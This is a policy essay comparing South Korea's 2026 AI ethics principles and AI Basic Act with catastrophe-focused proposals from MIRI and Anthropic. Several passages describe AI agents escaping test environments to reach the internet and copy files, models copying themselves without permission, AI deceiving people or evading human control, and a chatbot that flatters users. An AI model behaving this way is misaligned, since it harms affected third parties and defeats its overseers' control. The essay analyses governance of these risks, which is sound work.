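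The wording on safety is firmer than in 2020, when safety was the only requirement made up entirely of "strive to" clauses. In 2026 all three safety clauses are unqualified, and fairness is the principle where every clause requires only effort. Across the 2026 principles, eight of the twenty clauses require only effort at least in part, about the same share as in 2020.

#### Sustainability

The 2026 principles replaced technology's fitness for purpose with sustainability. This change added the natural environment, which none of the ten requirements of 2020 had mentioned, and removed the call for society to promote AI development from the basic principles. The government was still interested in growth, however. At the same meeting, ministers took up a roadmap for commercialising self-driving AI, ZDNet Korea reported.

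In May, sustainability was a principle, but the drafters later made it a value. It would probably have had more effect as a principle, because only principles have role tables. No role item calls for suppliers to measure or reduce the electricity or water their systems use. The drafters also list changes to jobs among the challenges in their preamble, but no item deals with people who lose their work to AI.

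#### Over-reliance

The drafters worried that people who leave too much to AI may lose some of their ability to think and decide for themselves, and they attributed this risk partly to design. Under the principles, suppliers should look for features that encourage excessive dependence and improve them where necessary, and users should keep in mind that an AI system may give them answers that match their preferences.

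This division makes sense because a supplier can see things a user can't. Someone who asks a chatbot every evening whether to leave a job may find its agreement convincing. The supplier can compare thousands of such conversations and check whether the chatbot agrees with nearly everyone.

#### More powerful actors

Under the accountability principle, those with more AI capability, data, staff or market influence should examine their effects on society more broadly and act accordingly. This applies to countries as well as companies. It addresses small firms' fair complaint that they can't run the tests a large developer can. But the principle sets no threshold, so each company can decide for itself whether it counts as powerful.

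### The safety passage

The third safety clause covers dangers to society as a whole. The explanation below it lists mass disinformation, advanced cyberattacks and biological risks that AI could amplify. It also includes the possibility that AI, as it becomes more autonomous, will deliberately deceive people, evade human control, or copy and spread itself, whether or not anyone intended it.

None of this was in the 2020 text. The 2026 drafters described what an AI system might do, which is more useful than the earlier definition of strong AI as sentient and self-aware.

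The practical advice is less detailed. Suppliers should check for such risks, prepare ways to prevent, limit or respond to them in proportion to their likelihood and impact, and, from the development stage, look for potential large-scale misuse. The government should monitor risks to infrastructure and cybersecurity and set up information-sharing. The drafters named no test for deception or self-replication, and no result that should stop a release. They asked academics, journalists and civic groups for independent research, but in this table only on how AI affects public opinion. The dangers appear only in the explanatory part, which comes with the disclaimer about new duties. The clause itself refers more generally to harm to society's safety and distorted public decision-making.

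### An agent that leaves its test

Suppose a developer uses a closed copy of a company network to test how well an AI agent finds security flaws. The agent finds a real flaw in the test system, reaches the internet and copies files from a hosting firm's server.

The developer is the supplier and the hosting firm is an affected party. Under the reliability table, the developer should set and manage the agent's access rights and range of operation before the test. Under the human-centredness table, there should be a means to check, limit or stop the agent. These items would help more in a case like Anthropic's, where a careful check of the settings might have found the configuration fault, than in one like OpenAI's, where the models got out through a flaw nobody knew about.

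The useful item for that kind of case is that suppliers should have a system for noticing and responding when AI exceeds its authority. The drafters explain that they do not expect anyone to predict everything an AI will do. A supplier would therefore breach the principle by failing to watch for an escape, not merely because one occurred. Somebody should be able to see the agent's traffic to outside addresses and cut it off before it reaches the files.

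Under the accountability tables, the developer should afterwards find the cause, correct it and give the hosting firm a quick way to seek redress. The developer's records of important decisions and changes should show who approved the test settings.

But the hosting firm can only ask for redress if it knows about the break-in, and no item clearly covers notification by the developer. Users should report malfunctions and safety risks to those concerned, so an outside tester using the agent would have to report the break-in. There is no matching item for suppliers, although they are usually the first to know. The closest item gives the government the task of arranging information-sharing after serious accidents. The drafters could have added one line explicitly asking suppliers to warn victims promptly.

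### Objections and replies

Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI and data policy at Gachon University, called the Principles a declaration of values, with no sanctions for ignoring them. Choi told The Korea Times that industries and companies should develop more concrete codes for their own services.

The ministry says it intended the Principles to carry no sanctions. Its director general for AI policy, Lee Jin-soo, said that law is the hard norm and ethics the soft one. Choi Woo-seok went further and said that if people follow the Principles properly, no additional regulation will be necessary. That may be true, but companies don't have to report anything, so the ministry can't know whether people are following them. Lee Ju-hee, a member of the National Assembly, said at the August debate that the Principles would need monitoring and support through legislation, which seems a safer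 plan.

The principles' lack of detail is a more serious complaint than their being voluntary, because a voluntary text can still be precise. Under the reliability principle, for instance, a supplier sets its own minimum level of performance. No single minimum suits both a medical scanner and a music recommender, so the principle will do little until someone sets figures for each field.

An industry official told The Korea Times that developers obviously have to do these things anyway. But according to the government's own slides, models from two of the world's leading developers entered outsiders' systems between April and July, so companies evidently can't be assumed to keep AI within its authority.

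At the August debate, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 초안 공개* (2026), Lee Ji-eun of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy asked that people affected by AI be notified, have a part in decisions, and have a way to object and procedures for redress. The final text has something on each of these, and its inclusion of redress improves on the 2020 Standards. But the drafters named no body to hear claims and set no deadline for answering them. Lee also wanted companies to have independent internal audits of their AI's social impact, but the suppliers' role items include no such audits.

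Hong Yun-hui, who chairs the non-profit Muui, thought the draft treated disabled people and minorities more clearly as holders of rights. Hong objected to the word "inclusiveness", which can sound like a favour granted by the majority, and suggested naming accessibility in the principle instead. The drafters kept the word, though one of the three clauses under it is about access.

Companies mostly wanted help applying the text. Kim Hyun-ju of the Korea AI and software industry association said firms mainly ask whether a provision covers their own service, and rarely ask what it means. Small firms without ethics staff needed a detailed commentary and an online advice channel. Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads AI safety at Kakao, welcomed a national standard but objected to including training data disclosure under transparency, because lawmakers had not settled the issue and the Principles might influence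 them. The concern is reasonable because the content of the 2018 PACT principles ended up in a statute. Under the final text, suppliers should still provide necessary information, such as the source, when they use copyrighted or other protected material.

### Since August

The National Research Foundation, which funds academic research, announced its own AI principles on 7 September. They have the same seven headings as the national text (박, 2026, *NRF, 연구관리 행정 업무에 적용할 7개 AI 윤리원칙 제시*). The foundation said that it did not yet use AI in any of its work and was setting standards for when it does. That is the right order, but it means the principles have not yet constrained any decisions. Another state agency had already certified the foundation in August as an organisation that complies with AI ethics, but compliance was presumably easy because the foundation wasn't using AI.

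In November the Interior Ministry issued design standards for public AI services. According to *AI가 안내하고 국민이 선택한다…행안부, 공공 AI 서비스 기준 마련* (한, 2026), a service should first explain its role and what it can help with, and citizens should confirm important matters and choose whether to provide information. The standards fit the national principles on human-centredness and transparency. They also have the kind of detail Choi Kyoung-jin had asked for, because a designer can tell whether a screen meets them.

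The ministry promised a commentary with examples for the second half of 2026. It also promised self-checklists for companies but set no firm date for them. Neither seems to have appeared by early December. For now, the only KISDI checklist available to companies is the older one, which follows the ten requirements of 2020. None of those requirements deals with over-reliance on AI.

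## How the Korean approach compares with a focus on catastrophic risk

"Risk-based" has two meanings in AI policy. Lawyers use it to describe a law that sets stricter duties for riskier uses, so that a hiring system carries more duties than a music recommender. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, places South Korea's AI Basic Act in this group. The other meaning is the view that AI policy should centre on preventing catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over AI. The people and groups who hold this view are the risk-focused camps. A law can be risk-based in the lawyers' sense and do almost nothing to prevent catastrophe.

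### What the risk-focused camps want

The camps disagree about how much AI development to stop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants a halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty claims that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. The treaty would ban such AI everywhere, mainly by limiting training. Developers would need approval for any training run above 10²² floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and nobody could train above 10²⁴. About thirty models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025, so the ban would cover new models trained with much less computation than some already in use. The full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would keep current, safe applications available.

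Software is hard to inspect, so MIRI would have states control the chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly half a million dollars' worth, would have to move to a monitored site. States would also restrict research that makes training much cheaper. As a last resort, they could attack a facility developing superintelligence.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, asks for less. In June 2026 he called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for government to have the power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That month Anthropic also proposed a mechanism for developers and governments to jointly slow or pause development. The company's reason, according to Quartz (2026), was that AI may soon be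 able to design its own successors.

Another measure is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. One example is the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The best-known promises to set such thresholds came from a summit in Seoul.

### The Seoul summit

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Naver and Samsung Electronics, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, and a smaller group of leaders backed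 cooperation between national safety institutes.

None of this was legally binding. The commitments are soft law about catastrophic risks, while much of the AI Basic Act is binding law about everyday harms, so which harms to prioritize is a separate question from which rules should be legally binding. A familiar weakness of the commitments is that each company sets its own thresholds.

### What is binding in South Korea

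Two articles of the AI Basic Act deal with ethics, one on the national principles and one on private ethics committees. Others cover transparency, safety, high-impact AI and fines, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English list of articles.

High-impact AI means systems in ten sensitive fields. These include student assessment in schools and public bodies' decisions about who qualifies for a service, according to the English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Operators have duties on user protection, oversight and records. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), they must also "make efforts" to assess effects on fundamental rights before they build the AI into a product, which is close to the "strive to" wording of the ethics texts.

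Article 32 covers the largest models. It applies only to systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, use the most advanced technology, and pose a risk of grave and widespread effects on life, physical safety or basic rights, ZDNet Korea reported in November 2026. The developer must find, assess and reduce risks, set up a system for monitoring and handling accidents, and submit the results to the minister. The Stimson Center notes that the same system can also count as high-impact, in which case both sets of duties apply.

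When the ministry drafted the threshold in 2025, no model met it, according to The Asia Business Daily. The European Union's threshold was ten times lower, and MIRI would ban training at a hundredth of the Korean figure. A compute threshold is easy to check, but it measures the computing used to train a model, not what the model can do. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability, so a dangerous model could stay under the threshold.

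The penalties are small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner). The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation, and can fine it for disobeying. But it has put off most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life, according to the US International Trade Administration. Shin & Kim report that the delay also covers corrective orders. Companies had wanted more relief, but the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves, Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*.

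Critics fault the Act both for its mandates and for its gaps. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, calls the mandates blunt and says they threaten the law's strengths. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, said in November 2026 that it was unclear who had which duties, and that the law lacked adequate procedures for settling blame and compensating victims when an AI agent causes an accident (ZDNet Korea).

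### The AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Institute, which opened on 27 November 2024 inside a state electronics laboratory, does the testing that KISDI's texts leave out. It has evaluated models from the government's Korean foundation model programme and took part in checks before Kakao and the National Assembly put AI into use. It and a Singaporean institute have studied how to test agents. It kept its evaluation results private for its first year and a half, but decided in June 2026 to publish them gradually, ZDNet Korea reported.

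Its director, Kim Myung-joo, told ZDNet Korea in November 2026 that the institute supplies evidence and leaves decisions to companies and the government. It does not license or halt releases, and it cannot require companies to show it a model. Kim said companies don't let the institute in just because it wants to run a test, and he hopes to secure access through diplomacy and changes to the rules. He has also asked the government for a test site, cut off from outside networks, for Korean companies to share, which seems a modest request after the July break-in at Hugging Face.

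### Five points of difference

| Point | South Korea | Risk-focused camps |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms come first | Mostly present ones, such as discrimination, privacy violations and unsafe products; the 2026 Principles mention loss of control in an explanatory passage | Extinction, loss of control, biological and cyber attacks |
| What kind of AI they have in mind | Any AI in use, from loan scoring to agents; the 2020 Standards set "strong AI" aside | The most capable systems, and the training that could produce superhuman ones |
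| Who decides | Ministries after public consultation, then each company for its own product | For MIRI, a council that begins with the United States and China; for Amodei, a government acting on test results |
| What is binding | The AI Basic Act, but not the Principles | Mandatory tests or limits on training, if governments adopt them |
| What would stop a release | The company's own decision, or a ministry order after a violation | A failed test, a crossed threshold, or a ban that applies before training starts |

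The last row matters most in practice. Suppose a Korean company is testing a new model, and the model copies itself to another machine without permission. Under the 2026 Principles, the company should respond in proportion to the danger, and the Safety Institute may never learn of the incident. If the model meets all three conditions in Article 32, the company must assess and reduce the risk and report to the minister, but no particular test result requires it to stop. Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block the release. Under MIRI's proposal, the company would have needed permission long before this point, or could not have trained the model at all.

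To close part of this gap, Kim Sung-won and nine other lawmakers introduced a bill on 3 August 2026 that would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. They argue that the current law has no adequate safety regime for such models, according to 안 (2026) in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*.

### The case for the Korean approach

Officials have argued openly that flexible norms keep pace with technology. In their writing and consultations, they have also implicitly assumed that present harms are certain and that public deliberation gives rules legitimacy.

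Present harms are certain. The chatbot Iruda insulted real people, and a biased system can refuse someone a loan. But a harm can be unlikely and still severe enough to prepare for, as families do when they buy fire insurance. The better argument for starting with present harms is that regulators can see whether a rule worked, which is much harder with a disaster that has never happened. This argument doesn't justify addressing only present harms.

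*Public deliberation gives legitimacy.* In 2026 the ministry restored accountability to the Principles after people commented on the draft, so the consultation had an effect. The objection is that deliberation is a way of choosing rules, and it can produce binding limits just as well as voluntary ones.

The premise has more force against MIRI's treaty. If South Korea joined, a Korean laboratory that wanted to train a model with more than 10²² operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, while its own government would at first have no seat on the council. Koreans could reasonably ask why they should accept that. MIRI would presumably answer that the two countries lead the field and that no agreement would work without them. That explains the arrangement, but it would still be unfair to South Korea.

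South Korea's record gives little support to the claim that flexible norms keep pace with AI. The 2020 Standards stood for more than five years while chatbots went from a novelty to a tool used by millions, whereas the ministry set up a group to revise the AI Basic Act about two months after it came into force. Binding rules can also be flexible if their numbers are easy to change. South Korea's compute threshold is in a decree, which the government can amend without a new statute, and MIRI's draft would let a technical body update its limits.

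In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to "slow the pace" (The Korea Herald, *AI acceleration*, 2026). South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replied that his country had no room to slow down, and that slowing is a different matter for a country that is catching up than for one that leads. He wanted bold, rapid development with effective safeguards. 박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*, interpreted this as an official commitment to speed up.

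Bae is right that a pause by South Korea alone would barely change what the world's most capable models can do. But every country except the leader can make this argument, and the leader can cite the countries behind it as a reason not to pause. The argument also gets weaker as South Korea catches up. The government has budgeted about 4.7 trillion won for its own frontier model and hopes to come close to China's best, the second vice minister said in 안's *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진* (2026). In October, Bae said the aim was to build the capacity to lead development with possible superintelligence in view, so the government can't leave the dangers of superintelligence to other governments.

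### The case for putting catastrophe first

*Severe harms may be irreversible.* A company can compensate someone it wrongly refused a loan, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it has spread, or perhaps an AI that has copied itself widely. The Korean objection is that such risks are too vague to regulate. Park and colleagues write that South Korea used international talks to question strict early duties aimed at risks that some saw as ill-defined.

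That is a fair criticism of MIRI's summary, which asserts that catastrophe is the most likely outcome without arguing for it. But a much weaker claim is enough to justify testing. If there were a 2 per cent chance that a model could help someone start a pandemic, a few weeks of tests before release would be a small delay by comparison. A ban on nearly all large training needs a stronger justification, because it would also cause irreversible harm, including the deaths of patients before a better drug arrives. MIRI would allow narrow medical uses, which reduces that harm but doesn't remove it.

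*Firms under competition will not restrain themselves.* MIRI describes a coordination problem in which nobody gains from an AI that escapes control, but nobody wants to fall behind. Anthropic, itself a developer, has given good evidence for this by asking for a way to slow down together with others, which suggests that it sees little point in slowing down alone. The Seoul commitments are evidence against this view, although a promise to stop proves little until a company has to give something up to keep it.

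Some people also suspect that leading developers want strict rules because small rivals can't afford to comply with them, and Axios expected Amodei's proposal to revive that suspicion. Even if it is correct, the tests could still be worth having, but the suspicion is a good reason for someone other than the leading developers to write them.

The claim that binding limits must come first is the weakest step in the argument, because a limit works only if rivals can check that others keep to it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two competing countries. Both will keep to it if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But computing power grows during the pause, so a secret programme needs less and less time to reach the frontier at which development was frozen, and the other side has less time to respond.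 In one worked example, the pause holds through month 18.9. Verified safety research on both sides extends it to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The months depend on the inputs Gan chose, but the mechanism is plausible, and it means that a pause only provides time, which somebody still has to use.

The other premises also don't show that catastrophic risk should come first. Governments can require tests for a handful of very large developers without delaying rules on hiring or lending, and South Korea already has both kinds of duty in one statute. Mandatory testing before release is probably the best of these proposals for South Korea, because it needs no treaty and the country already has an institute that can run the tests. Other governments are moving in the same direction. Australia plans to require independent evaluations, and a New York law that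 takes effect in 2027 will give companies 72 hours to report serious safety incidents, according to ZDNet Korea.

### Where KISDI's work fits

KISDI did the working-level drafting of the 2026 Principles, and the National Information Society Agency does the same for the revision of the AI Basic Act. ZDNet Korea reported in September that the revision draws on a group of about fifty people, with sections for academics, industry and civil society. The Safety Institute evaluates models and the ministry enforces the law. KISDI does neither, so it can affect catastrophic risk mainly through the norms it helps write and the questions it teaches companies to ask.

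Some of those norms may become law in another way. Under the Principles, suppliers should set an agent's access rights before it runs. A bill that Kim Hyun and eleven others introduced in June, before the ministry finished the Principles, would legally require a similar step. KISDI's ethical impact assessment also resembles the rights assessment in the Act, except that under the Act the operator assesses its own system.

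It would be easy to link the Principles more directly to the Safety Institute's evaluations. The ministry still has to give companies a commentary on the Principles, and KISDI could use it to tell them which evaluations to request before releasing an agent and which results should lead them to delay the release.
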